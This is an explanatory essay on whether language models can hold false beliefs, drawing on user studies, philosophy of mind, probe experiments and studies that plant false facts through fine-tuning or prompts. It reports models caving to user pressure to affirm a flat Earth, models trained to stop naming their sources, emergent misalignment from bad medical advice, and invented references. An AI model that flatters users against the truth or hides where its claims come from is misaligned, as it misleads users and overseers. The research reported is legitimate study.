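Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot makes a mistake, a user called Alice points it out, and the chatbot apologises. In one, it suggests nursing or teaching to Alice, who would prefer engineering and asks whether it would have said the same to a boy. In another, it gets the time of her restaurant booking wrong. In the third, it gives her a reference to an article that doesn't exist. This is a hallucination, a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact.

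Participants chose between a simple apology, one that expressed sympathy, and one that explained the mistake. They generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured sympathy when the mistake was biased career advice and had no clear preference when it was an invented reference.

The chatbot's explanations differed in kind, which may have affected these choices. For the booking, it says that it didn't account for the time zone, as a person might. For the career advice, it mentions a "biased assumption" that a woman would be interested in teaching, and says this reflects stereotypes in its training data. In Malle's terms, this explanation gives a belief and the causal history behind it. For the invented reference, the chatbot says only that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them. This gives a cause but doesn't suggest that the chatbot believed the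 article existed. The study wasn't designed to compare these kinds of explanation, and the mistakes also differed in other ways. A later experiment could keep the mistake the same and vary only whether the chatbot cites a belief or a cause.

When participants described chatbots in their own words, about 66% of their comments on whether chatbots are humanlike stressed that they lack emotions, consciousness or independence, and only 3% described them as humanlike. One participant wrote that chatbots "do not think, just spit out info in a mostly random pattern". Asked whether chatbots are responsible for what they do, participants mostly replied that a chatbot is only code or a machine, or that the humans behind it are responsible.

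These comments are about chatbots in general, and people may talk differently about a particular mistake. The researchers also asked for reactions to each mistake. For the career advice, they sorted the answers mainly by how serious people thought the mistake was and whether it made them distrust the chatbot. About 40% called it minor and 19% called it major. People said in ratings that they would trust the chatbot more after the wrong booking time than after the biased advice or the invented reference. These results don't show whether people thought the chatbot had believed what it said. Someone told that a reference doesn't exist could be angry whether they think the chatbot lied, was mistaken or malfunctioned.

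### Ratings of minds and attributions of beliefs

Much of the research on how people see chatbots uses questionnaires about general mental capacities. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked people in 2024 whether they thought ChatGPT was conscious. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) measured the extent to which children thought a chatbot could see, hear, know, feel or decide, and related their answers to brain activity. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) is about how a chatbot's description changes such judgments.

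These studies measure whether people think an agent has a mind, which doesn't determine how they explain a particular mistake. Everyone agrees that Mara has a mind, but they can still disagree about whether she opened box A because of a false belief, a craving for crackers or a slip. Someone who denies that a satnav is conscious can still say that it "thinks we're still on the motorway" and correctly predict that it is about to announce the wrong exit. In the terms of the Bayesian models, the questionnaires measure people's views about *M*, the kind of mind an agent has, whereas an explanation of a mistake concerns *B*, what the agent believes in this case.

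The scores also depend on which capacities the researchers ask about. In the apology study, participants gave chatbots an average of 2.4 out of 7 on a scale that combined beliefs with consciousness, free will and emotions, but 3.8 on a scale that included remembering, thinking and making plans. Participants who gave low scores on the first scale may still have attributed beliefs to chatbots, because someone who thinks chatbots have beliefs but no feelings would also give a low score.

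A better test would be closer to the one Wimmer and Perner gave to children. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a meeting is in room 4, and the organiser later moves it to room 9. Some participants learn that the chatbot can read the updated calendar, and others learn that it can't. Both groups predict where it will send a visitor who asks for the meeting, and how it will answer another question that depends on the same information, such as which floor to go to. If participants expect room 4 and the matching floor only when the chatbot can't read the calendar, they are using something like a false belief to predict what it will do. Dietz and colleagues came close to this with the smart speakers, but they asked about a single action and didn't ask participants to explain a mistake. The chatbot experiments described above measured expected success, trust and choices.

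Such a test would also need a third group, who learn that nobody told the chatbot where the meeting is. People expect an ignorant person to hesitate or ask, but a user who has heard of hallucinations may expect an ignorant chatbot to name a room as confidently as a mistaken chatbot would. That user would need other evidence to distinguish ignorance from a mistake, such as whether the chatbot names the same room when asked again.

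## Whether a language model can hold a false belief

A user who expects a chatbot to send a visitor to the old meeting room is predicting its behavior as if it had a false belief. The prediction can be right even if the chatbot has no beliefs. Whether it has any depends on how language models work and on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about both.

### How a language model produces a sentence

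A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each one into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of calculation. Each layer updates the list for a token using the lists for the tokens before it, so the numbers for "Australia" in "the capital of Australia is" can reflect that the sentence is about a capital. The model uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation depends on a fixed set of numbers called weights, which come from training. Developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge amount of text, then adjust them further so that the model gives the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

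Suppose a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Its weights may carry the wrong information, or they may carry the right information and the program happened to pick an unlikely token. The user may have asked for a wrong answer to put in a quiz, or hinted that they wanted the answer "Sydney". People also say false things they don't believe when they lie, act, joke or misspeak. A false sentence is therefore weak evidence of a false belief until an observer knows more about what produced it.

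### Who would hold the belief

When people say that "the chatbot" believes something, they could mean the trained model, a single conversation or the character that the chatbot presents.

The trained model is the same for every user. If it learned from old text that Pluto is the ninth planet, the mistake can appear in anyone's conversation. A single conversation adds whatever the user has said in it. If someone tells a chatbot that the meeting is in room 4, that information is available only in that conversation, unless the developer has added a memory feature that keeps notes on each user. The character is whoever the text presents as speaking, which is usually a helpful assistant but can be anyone. If a user asks the model to play a medieval astronomer, the astronomer will say that the sun goes round the earth. The astronomer has a false belief, in the way that characters in novels do,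 but the same model can describe the solar system correctly a moment later.

The philosopher Grace Helton holds that a state is a belief only if its holder can change it in response to strong evidence against it, so it matters what counts as the holder. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so nothing a user says can correct them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that a model can still learn within a conversation, from examples or corrections. They allow that the model might then have beliefs only while it is processing a conversation, and mere stored representations in its weights. In that case, the outdated claim about Pluto would become a false belief only when a conversation brought it up.

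### States inside the model

The best argument that language models have beliefs starts with evidence that they represent things internally. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists, such as "F5 D6 C3", included no rules and no picture of the board. The model learned to continue a list with moves that were nearly always legal.

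Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They trained a probe, a separate program that receives only the model's internal numbers, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time. But the probe might have reconstructed the board from traces of the moves in those numbers, even if the model never did. So the researchers changed the numbers to represent a different board. The model's predictions changed too, and included moves that were illegal in the actual game.

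This resembles Mara's search in the wrong drawer. The model's representation of the board explains its move, which is wrong because the actual board is different. The result is also stronger than a correct prediction of the model's behaviour would be, because the researchers changed the representation itself and saw the effect.

Goldstein and Levinstein combine this with other studies to argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representing the world. They argue that the models' internal states carry information, affect what the models produce, take part in something like reasoning, mirror the structure of what they stand for (directions or colours, for example), and arise from a process of selection, in this case training. Some findings are less favourable. Othello-GPT seems to choose its moves partly by many separate rules of thumb, which looks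 less like reasoning from a picture of the board.

To be a belief, a representation must also work together with desires to guide action. A street map represents a city without believing anything about it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence that language models have beliefs and desires inconclusive. They think the most serious threat to the claim that models have them is instability, since a small change in a question's wording can change the answer. An internal state that stands for Canberra does only part of what a belief does if it guides the answer to one wording but not to another.

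They suggest two possible replies. One is that each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a conversation about chess need not agree with one about poetry. Each belief would then last only as long as its conversation, and an observer who found a false belief in one conversation couldn't assume that the next would share it. The other reply is that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers. The model might then believe that the capital of Australia is Canberra but say "Sydney" to a user who seems to want that answer.

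The second reply needs independent support, because an observer who is free to attribute any desire can make sense of almost any set of answers, as with Bennett's screaming animal. Researchers would have more reason to accept the reply if they found an internal state that still represented Canberra while the model was writing "Sydney".

### Four requirements for a belief representation

With people, researchers can make it worthwhile to report a belief honestly. Suppose someone states a probability *x* that it will rain, and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it does and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. If the person's real degree of belief is *p*, the payment they expect is

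1 − *p*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *p*)*x*²,

which is highest when *x* = *p*. Someone who is 70% sure expects 79 cents for saying 0.7 and only 70 cents for claiming to be certain.

A language model can't collect the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They set four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

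- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the state obeys logic and probability, and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read the state in the same way across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state when it produces text, in the way that an agent relies on a belief.

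A state can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but none of their statements were negated, as in "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on some other negations. A state that gives "Paris is the capital of France" a probability of 0.9 should give its denial 0.1. If it gives both 0.9, it is probably tracking something other than truth, perhaps which words tend to occur together.

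Claims can also be coherent without being accurate. The claims that are true within a well-plotted novel can be perfectly consistent, and so can much of what most people in a country believe. Collin Burns and colleagues searched for belief mainly by looking for coherent states, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that too many things besides beliefs are coherent.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity: the pattern in a model's internal numbers that separated true from false statements about cities was different for plain and negated statements. They also tested for use by altering a model's internal state so that it marked a true statement as false, or the reverse, and then asking the model whether the statement was true. If such changes regularly make the model's answers worse, that is evidence that it relies on the state. But a model could use a belief to inform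 or deceive someone, so researchers can't always predict what text the belief should lead to.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat the accuracy requirement as a starting point for finding false beliefs, for much the same reason that Dennett presumed beliefs to be true by default. Researchers first find a state that is usually right and then look for the cases where it is wrong. But on settled questions, "true" and "widely accepted" nearly always coincide, so a probe may find either one.

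When a myth is popular, what people often say differs from what is true. *Language Without Propositions* (Mácha, 2026) cites evidence that the claim that people use only 10% of their brains occurs much more often in text than the correct statement does. If a model had an internal state that marked this claim as true, that state might be a false belief, or it might only track what people say. To distinguish these, researchers could ask the model what most people think about the brain and how much of it people actually use. A state that tracks what people say should guide only the first answer, whereas a false belief should also guide the second and any advice that depends on it.

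### Patterns in what the model does

Dennett's followers don't think anyone needs to find such a state. People attributed beliefs to each other successfully long before anyone could examine a living brain. On this view, a chatbot has beliefs if treating it as a believer yields many reliable predictions that are hard to make any other way.

Robert Stalnaker defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief, and one's other beliefs, were true. Mara's trip to the left drawer would get her the keys if they were there. Similarly, a chatbot that names Sydney as the capital of Australia would inform the user if Sydney were the capital. But the same answer might also please a user who wanted to hear "Sydney", whatever the capital is. An observer who doesn't know what the chatbot is trying to do can't tell from the answer what, if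 anything, it believes about Australia.

Programs that carry out tasks, such as coding agents, are easier to interpret. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a file, then moves the file without telling the agent. The agent tries to open the file in the old folder, gets an error message and starts searching elsewhere. The agent gets its goals from the user, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as a complication, but this helps an observer because the instruction shows what the agent is trying to do. The observer can then use the agent's false belief about where the file is to predict both the mistake and how the agent will recover from it.

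The usual objection is that this standard attributes beliefs to too many things, including Dennett's chess computer and perhaps even his thermostat. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, while a language model has belief-like states about nearly everything that people can put into words, and can combine them. He suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how freely it can be used in reasoning. Some human cases already seem to require this. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but often don't work out what that would imply about the rest of the world. Andy Egan suggests that such delusions are halfway between belief and imagination.

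Eric Schwitzgebel's term "belief*" avoids part of the dispute. It refers to a state attributed on the basis of belief-like behaviour, without the claim that the state is a belief in every sense. An observer can say that the coding agent believes* the file is in the old folder, and use that to predict, rightly or wrongly, what the agent will do next. A realist such as Jerry Fodor would answer that the interesting question is about belief itself. For Fodor, the behaviour is evidence of internal representations with the right structure, and a system could behave that way without having them.

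Unstable answers are also a bigger problem for Dennett's followers than for those who look for beliefs inside the model. On Dennett's view, a belief is just a pattern in behavior, so if a model's answer changes whenever someone rewords the question, the model has no belief on the matter.

### The model as an actor

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that people think of a chatbot as playing a role. Users can then explain what the character says by the character's beliefs and desires, without attributing them to the model. This approach explains some strange errors well. Shevlin describes a test in which the model Claude ran a vending-machine business in Anthropic's offices. Claude said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The model was playing a shopkeeper, and a human shopkeeper might well say this, so it seems pointless to ask how the model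 came to hold a false belief about its clothes.

Shanahan and colleagues also describe a guessing game in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object and the user asks questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. The character claimed to have an object in mind from the start, but nothing had determined which one. An observer who attributed to it a belief about one particular object would have been wrong, even though every answer made sense.

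The best objection is that a role normally has an actor behind it. Shevlin points out that a character on stage sounds angry because a real person intends it to, and Shanahan and colleagues recognise the problem. The problem is especially hard to avoid when explaining a mistake. Suppose an actor improvising a geography teacher says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Unless the actor meant the teacher to be ignorant, people will conclude that the actor was wrong. When a chatbot playing a well-informed assistant says the same thing, the role doesn't explain the error either, because a well-informed assistant would have said "Canberra".

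A defender of the role-play view can say that the training text supplies what an actor normally would, because millions of people with real beliefs wrote it. A model can recombine patterns from their writing without having beliefs of its own. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result makes sense although nobody planned it. He thinks this fits early models, which drifted between voices, better than current assistants, which keep a fairly stable personality, take in new documents and act on them.

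That is a good reason to think that something in the system keeps track of information whichever character is speaking. But keeping track of information doesn't show that the system has beliefs, since Othello-GPT also keeps track of a board. The role-play view is more convincing when an error fits the character, as with the astronomer or the blazer, than when it breaks character.

### Indifference to truth

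Some philosophers deny that language models have beliefs at all. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that chatbots produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt distinguished liars, who care what the truth is and try to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Hicks and colleagues think chatbot text is at least "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead, because the system's job is to produce convincing text. On their view, a chatbot is no more concerned with the truth when it correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital than when it wrongly names Sydney.

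A scholar who wrongly believes that an article exists has usually seen something like it and misremembered. Dennett would look for a history of that kind before attributing the false belief. A language model can invent a reference by combining an author, a title and a journal that plausibly go together, without having encountered such an article. That looks more like ignorance than false belief, but a reader can't tell this from the wording.

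Herrmann and Levinstein think arguments of this type rest on confusing what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured organisms that left more offspring, and some of them came to track the truth because that helped them reproduce. In the same way, a model trained to predict a physics textbook might do better if it represented some physics. The finished model may therefore distinguish true sentences from false ones even if its designers didn't care which were true and it wasn't trained to tell them apart.

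This reply doesn't fully answer an argument from Mácha. Mácha argues that only something like a proposition can be true or false, and that language models have no internal unit that corresponds to one. Such a unit would have a truth value or a probability of being true, would be linked to a state of affairs, and could be found and changed independently. Nicola De Cao and colleagues reported a case that suggests models have no unit that meets the last of these conditions. They corrected a model that gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia" to make it say "Windhoek". The correction also made the model less likely to say "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

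But a belief may not need to be stored in a separate place where it can be changed without changing the others. Nobody has shown that human brains store beliefs this way, and Dennett's case for belief never depended on it. The Othello experiment is also a small counterexample to the claim that nothing in a model can be changed this way, because when researchers changed a model's internal representation of the board, its moves changed accordingly. David Chalmers thinks researchers may be able to find propositions in the middle layers of language models, while Mácha thinks developers would have to build them in from the beginning.

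These arguments also affect which words people should use for a chatbot's errors. Mácha objects that "hallucination" suggests that the model perceives things, that it knows the truth and has merely misperceived it, and that such errors are rare malfunctions. Mácha still uses the word because it is customary, but mentions "confabulation" and "fabrication" as less misleading. "Bullshit" doesn't suggest perception, but it does suggest that the chatbot understands what truth is and could choose to respect it, as a human bullshitter could. Even "mistake" can imply that the chatbot was trying to get the answer right. When nobody has investigated the cause of an error, "false statement" is the safest choice because it describes the text without implying a cause.

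### What a user can reasonably say

Users may have good reason to talk about a chatbot's beliefs even if it has none, just as they do with Donald Duck's. Shevlin therefore separates whether such attributions are true from whether they are appropriate, and compares three frameworks. On the "mindless machines" view, they are neither. On the "mere roleplay" view, they are not literally true, but they are useful as long as users treat them somewhat like statements about fiction. On the third view, language models are "minimal cognitive agents", and some attributions of belief and desire may be both true and appropriate, without implying emotions or consciousness.

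The frameworks leave out that an attribution can be true but unwise. Even if a companion chatbot has beliefs about its user, saying so may encourage the user to think that it also cares about them. Shevlin raises a related problem for the role-play view. Makers of companion apps often design them to make users forget that they are talking to a character, so the detachment that the view recommends may be hard to maintain.

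Shevlin rejects the "mindless machines" view, arguing that a system's only predicting the next word doesn't rule out its having beliefs. Following Marr, he holds that one system can have several correct descriptions at different levels. A description of someone's neurons, for example, doesn't make it false that she wants her keys. He accepts that some mental concepts, such as imagery, depend on *how* a system does something. People with aphantasia, who report little or no mental imagery, can still judge whether two objects match when one is rotated, and we say that they do it without imagery rather than with another kind of imagery. Shevlin thinks belief depends less on mechanism than imagery does, which Fodor would dispute.

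*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, including Shevlin, 2025) defends everyday attributions more directly. It argues that people's readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots is some evidence that the concept of belief applies to chatbots, though other evidence can override it. To show that an explanation by beliefs is unnecessary, a critic must establish that the technical explanation competes with it and is better. The explanation "It predicts the next token" may not compete with it. That explanation also fits every possible answer equally well, so it doesn't help predict which answer a chatbot will give.

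Their defence covers belief and desire only in a thin sense, such as having an internal state with the right content and effects. They are much more cautious about consciousness. They admit that a thin account might be wrong about human belief, but argue that a model which satisfied it would still have a real but simpler mental state. A critic could reply that this is no longer a claim about belief, as Fodor might say of "belief*".

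The weak point is the evidence from everyday attribution. People readily attributed understanding to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from 1966, and Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that such attributions can be mistaken. It is also unclear what users mean when they say what a chatbot or a satnav "thinks", since they may only be predicting what it will do next.

Users can judge a belief attribution by whether it leads them to the right correction. Saying "It thinks the meeting is in room 4" is helpful if it prompts someone to give the chatbot the new room number. The same attribution becomes misleading if they then assume the chatbot will remember the number next week, because the number may be stored only in the current conversation.

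### What each position predicts about errors

The positions make different predictions about what should accompany an error. The table shows how they might apply to a chatbot that says Sydney is the capital of Australia.

| Explanation of the error | What else should be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An internal state represents Sydney as the capital and guides the text | A probe that works on other subjects finds this state, and changing it also changes related answers, such as where parliament meets | The state represents Canberra, or changing it makes no difference |
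| The chatbot's behaviour as a whole fits a belief that Sydney is the capital | Its related answers and actions fit Sydney, however the user words the question | A harmless rewording produces "Canberra" |
| The character it is playing believes this | The answer changes when the user asks for a different character | The error is the same in every role |
| It has no belief on the matter and produces whatever sounds plausible | Errors follow common wordings, and related answers often contradict each other | Its answers agree with each other even when common wordings favour a contradiction |

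More than one row can apply. An internal state that represents Sydney as the capital should normally produce the pattern of behaviour in the second row, so only examining the model's internal states can separate these two explanations. Different errors by the same model may also need different explanations. An outdated statement about Pluto could come from a false belief, while an invented reference could come from a lack of relevant information.

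Inconsistent answers could mean that the model has no belief, or that a change of wording led it to play a different character. To test this, researchers could reword the question while keeping the character fixed, then change the character while keeping the question fixed. If the answers vary only when the character changes, role-play is the better explanation.

Mácha also predicts that cleaner training data will not stop models from producing fluent, confident inventions, because the fault lies in how models represent facts. Developers could test this by training similar models on more and less reliable text and comparing how often they invent claims about things that neither text mentions. If the models trained on more reliable text did this much less often, Mácha's explanation would look weaker. Otherwise, the result would support it, though a model that represented propositions perfectly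 well might also guess when it lacked information.

A single failure doesn't show that a model lacks a belief or an ability. Grzankowski and colleagues mention a well-known riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given this answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. That could show they don't follow the story, but people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah who took them.

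Other errors come from the form in which a model receives text. A model may miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few larger chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", not as separate letters. An observer who attributes the miscount to a false belief about spelling may be misjudging the model's input, much as one might misjudge what a robot's camera can see. One could test this by typing the word with spaces between the letters and asking again.

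## Which failures of AI systems a false belief explains

A chatbot's wrong answer can have as many causes as Mara's trip to the wrong box. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all, but an observer can still ask whether an error behaves as it would if a false belief had caused it. Take again the chatbot that sends visitors to room 4, on the ground floor, after the organiser has moved the meeting to room 9, upstairs. If the chatbot has a false belief about the room, four things should be true of the error:

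1. It survives rewording. The chatbot says room 4 whether the visitor asks where the meeting is or which door to knock on.
2. It shows in related answers. The chatbot tells a visitor with a heavy bag that there is no need to take the lift.
3. It guides choices as well as statements. If the chatbot can order a projector for the meeting, it has the projector sent to room 4.
4. It changes in response to good evidence. The chatbot switches to room 9 when it reads the organiser's message, but not just because a visitor asks whether it is sure.

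Any one of these tests can mislead. A phrase the model has learned by rote may survive rewording, and a chatbot that agrees with everyone will accept the organiser's message too. An observer should therefore offer a bad reason as well as good evidence, and see whether the chatbot responds to them differently.

### Predicting decisions from stated probabilities

If a model's statements and choices come from the same belief, an observer should be able to predict one from the other. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. Each model judged 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

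The models answered 16 separate prompts about every case, three for a probability and 13 for a decision. Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. In one prompt, the instruction was to act if the probability was at least 1/3. In another, missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Another offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. For an event with probability *p*, the bet is worth taking when 2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, which is again when *p* is more than 1/3.

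Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single degree of belief, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision they used the formula

ln(Pr(act) / (1 − Pr(act))) = α + β ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where β is positive, so that a higher *z* always makes the model more likely to act. They estimated α and β from some of the cases. For new cases, they worked out *z* from the model's probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, or did the reverse.

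The predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much worse for weaker models, which also tended to act only at higher probabilities when the decision was a bet. For the most capable models, the answer to one plain question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

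On problems like these, capable models do well on rewording and on choices. Once Smolin and Wilder had estimated a capable model's degree of belief, the true outcome usually added little information about what the model would decide. An observer likewise predicts what Maxi will do from where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. But the models learned about the outcome only from the case description, so the outcome had few other ways to influence them. The experiment also tested degrees of belief whether right or wrong, in one-off decisions with no chance to correct the model afterwards.

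The study also bears on whether a belief belongs to the model or only to a single conversation. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about the same case several times, and the researchers asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. An observer who finds a false belief in one conversation should therefore check for it in a new one before attributing it to the model as a whole.

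### Wrong or outdated training data

Language models copy errors from their training text (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). It is hard to know which texts caused an ordinary error. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented news stories, textbook passages and other documents that took a false claim for granted, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages because without them the model brought up the claim when nobody had asked about it.

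The researchers planted 24 false claims and tested how far each one spread. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. The model usually answered as if the planted claims were true, except for some that contradicted basic science or history.

Telling an untrained model the false claim in a persuasive prompt also worked well on these tasks. But when the researchers told the models to scrutinise what they had learned and reason from first principles, the prompted model often dropped the claim, while the trained one mostly kept it. An observer who looked only at related answers and choices would have missed this difference.

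In a four-turn debate, another model pointed out contradictions that followed from the planted claim, and the trained model often argued back. Slocum and colleagues take this resistance as a sign of deep belief, but on Helton's view, a state that strong evidence cannot change is not a belief. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the model had read 40,000 documents supporting the claim and was hearing from only one critic. A fairer test of whether the model responds to evidence would let it look up the temperature in several oven manuals and recipe books.

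Models treated some of the planted claims as true only part of the time. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. For plausible claims, such as the one about baking temperature, a false belief best explains the resulting mistakes. Natural errors may be less consistent, because training text usually includes corrections of a real myth alongside the myth itself.

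### A false document in the conversation

A model can also get false information from a file, a web page or the output of a program it has run. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), the researchers put a false statement in a marked section of the prompt and questioned Qwen3-8B, a small model. It sometimes based its answers on the statement, but those answers almost always mentioned where the statement came from. On simple questions, only 9% of its responses used the statement as if it were the model's own knowledge.

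Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's middle layers with a method that translates the numbers in those layers into words the model is leaning towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often when the prompt contained a false statement than when it contained no statement. So the untrained model seems to have followed the document while representing it as untrue. When they trained the model on documents about 10,000 other false statements, the 9% rose to 86% and the words of doubt largely disappeared. They then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. They warn that this made their measure less trustworthy, since a model can learn to stop naming its source without believing anything new.

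These statements mostly contradicted things the model had already learned. A calendar entry for a meeting contradicts nothing, because the model has no other information about the room. If the chatbot answers "the calendar says room 4", it has correctly reported what is in the calendar. If it also orders the projector for room 4 and switches to room 9 after reading the organiser's message, a false belief explains its behaviour well, though the belief may last only as long as the conversation.

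### Agreement with a mistaken user

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla tried to talk models out of five well-established claims, such as that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. In each conversation, the user pressured the model for 20 turns without offering evidence against the claim itself. The user appealed to friendship, argued that a model trained on text cannot really know anything, or used the model's earlier concessions against it.

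Every model gave in to the user at some point. In one conversation, after the user asked GPT-4o to trust the user's judgment over its own, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp in a vast room. This description fits the false claim, so it would pass the test of related answers. But a false belief is a poor explanation for what GPT-4o said, because it had rejected the same claim earlier in the conversation and had learned nothing new about the Earth since.

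Training on human ratings is a better explanation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. The model may also have been pretending. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but acknowledge that they could not rule out unannounced pretence.

The finding that every model gave way is weaker than it sounds, because a single lapse was enough to count and each model had 100 turns per claim, spread over five conversations. If the turns were independent, a model that lapsed on 3% of them would lapse at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. They were not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Suspending judgment also counted as giving way, but a person might concede to a philosopher that nobody can be certain the Earth is round and still act on the belief that it is. The researchers did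 not test any people.

The newer models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on the older ones. They gave in mainly to arguments about whether they could know anything. Those models now have successors, so the result is weak evidence of how easily the latest ones give in.

### Statements in character

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny having heard of DNA. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such a model treats the character's mistakes as true. They gave Llama 3.3 70B fifteen historical characters to play, some real people and some typical figures of their time, and collected false claims that each would have accepted. One of Darwin's was that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether.

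The researchers wrote such a claim into the conversation as if the model had just made it, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives results for three ways of further training the model. The last column shows how far the claims moved on an internal scale, measured with a probe, where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 is typical of true ones.

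| Further training | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim | Movement towards "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 example answers in character | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| A longer procedure meant to instil the character's outlook | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Bad medical advice, with no historical character | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

After the short training, the model played the character very convincingly but rarely defended the character's false claims, though it defended 65% of the true ones. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character, so it had not simply dropped the role. When a model makes a false statement after an ordinary request to play Darwin, the role therefore explains the statement better than a false belief does.

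The longer training brought the model much closer to having the character's beliefs. The bad medical advice is a different case, because training on it can make a model harmful in many unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The false claims in that row were about other subjects, and included denials of historical atrocities. The row's last column refers to the historical claims, for which the results changed the most.

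Withdrawing a claim is only weak evidence that the model didn't believe it. The model trained on bad advice defended 35% of the ordinary truths it appeared to have asserted. The challenge also mentions experts without saying what they think or why, and a sensible person might back down too. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is. Even so, a statement's probe score helped predict whether the model would defend it.

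### Invented references and the reward for guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o replied "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the other two gave different titles, universities and years. None gave the right title or year. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July (or 7 March, depending on the date format), 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn.

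A model with a false belief about the birthday should have given the same date each time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls answers that change between attempts confabulations, and treats the changes as a sign that the model has no stable belief. But a repeated answer does not prove that the model has one, because a model that always picks the most likely next token will repeat the same guess every time. An observer should then ask related questions, such as who supervised the dissertation or what its second chapter is about.

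Even a model that had read only true sentences would guess in this way. In the first stage of training, it can learn that "Greetings" is right and "Greatings" is wrong, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has never seen an obscure person's birthday has no basis for choosing the right date over the other 364.

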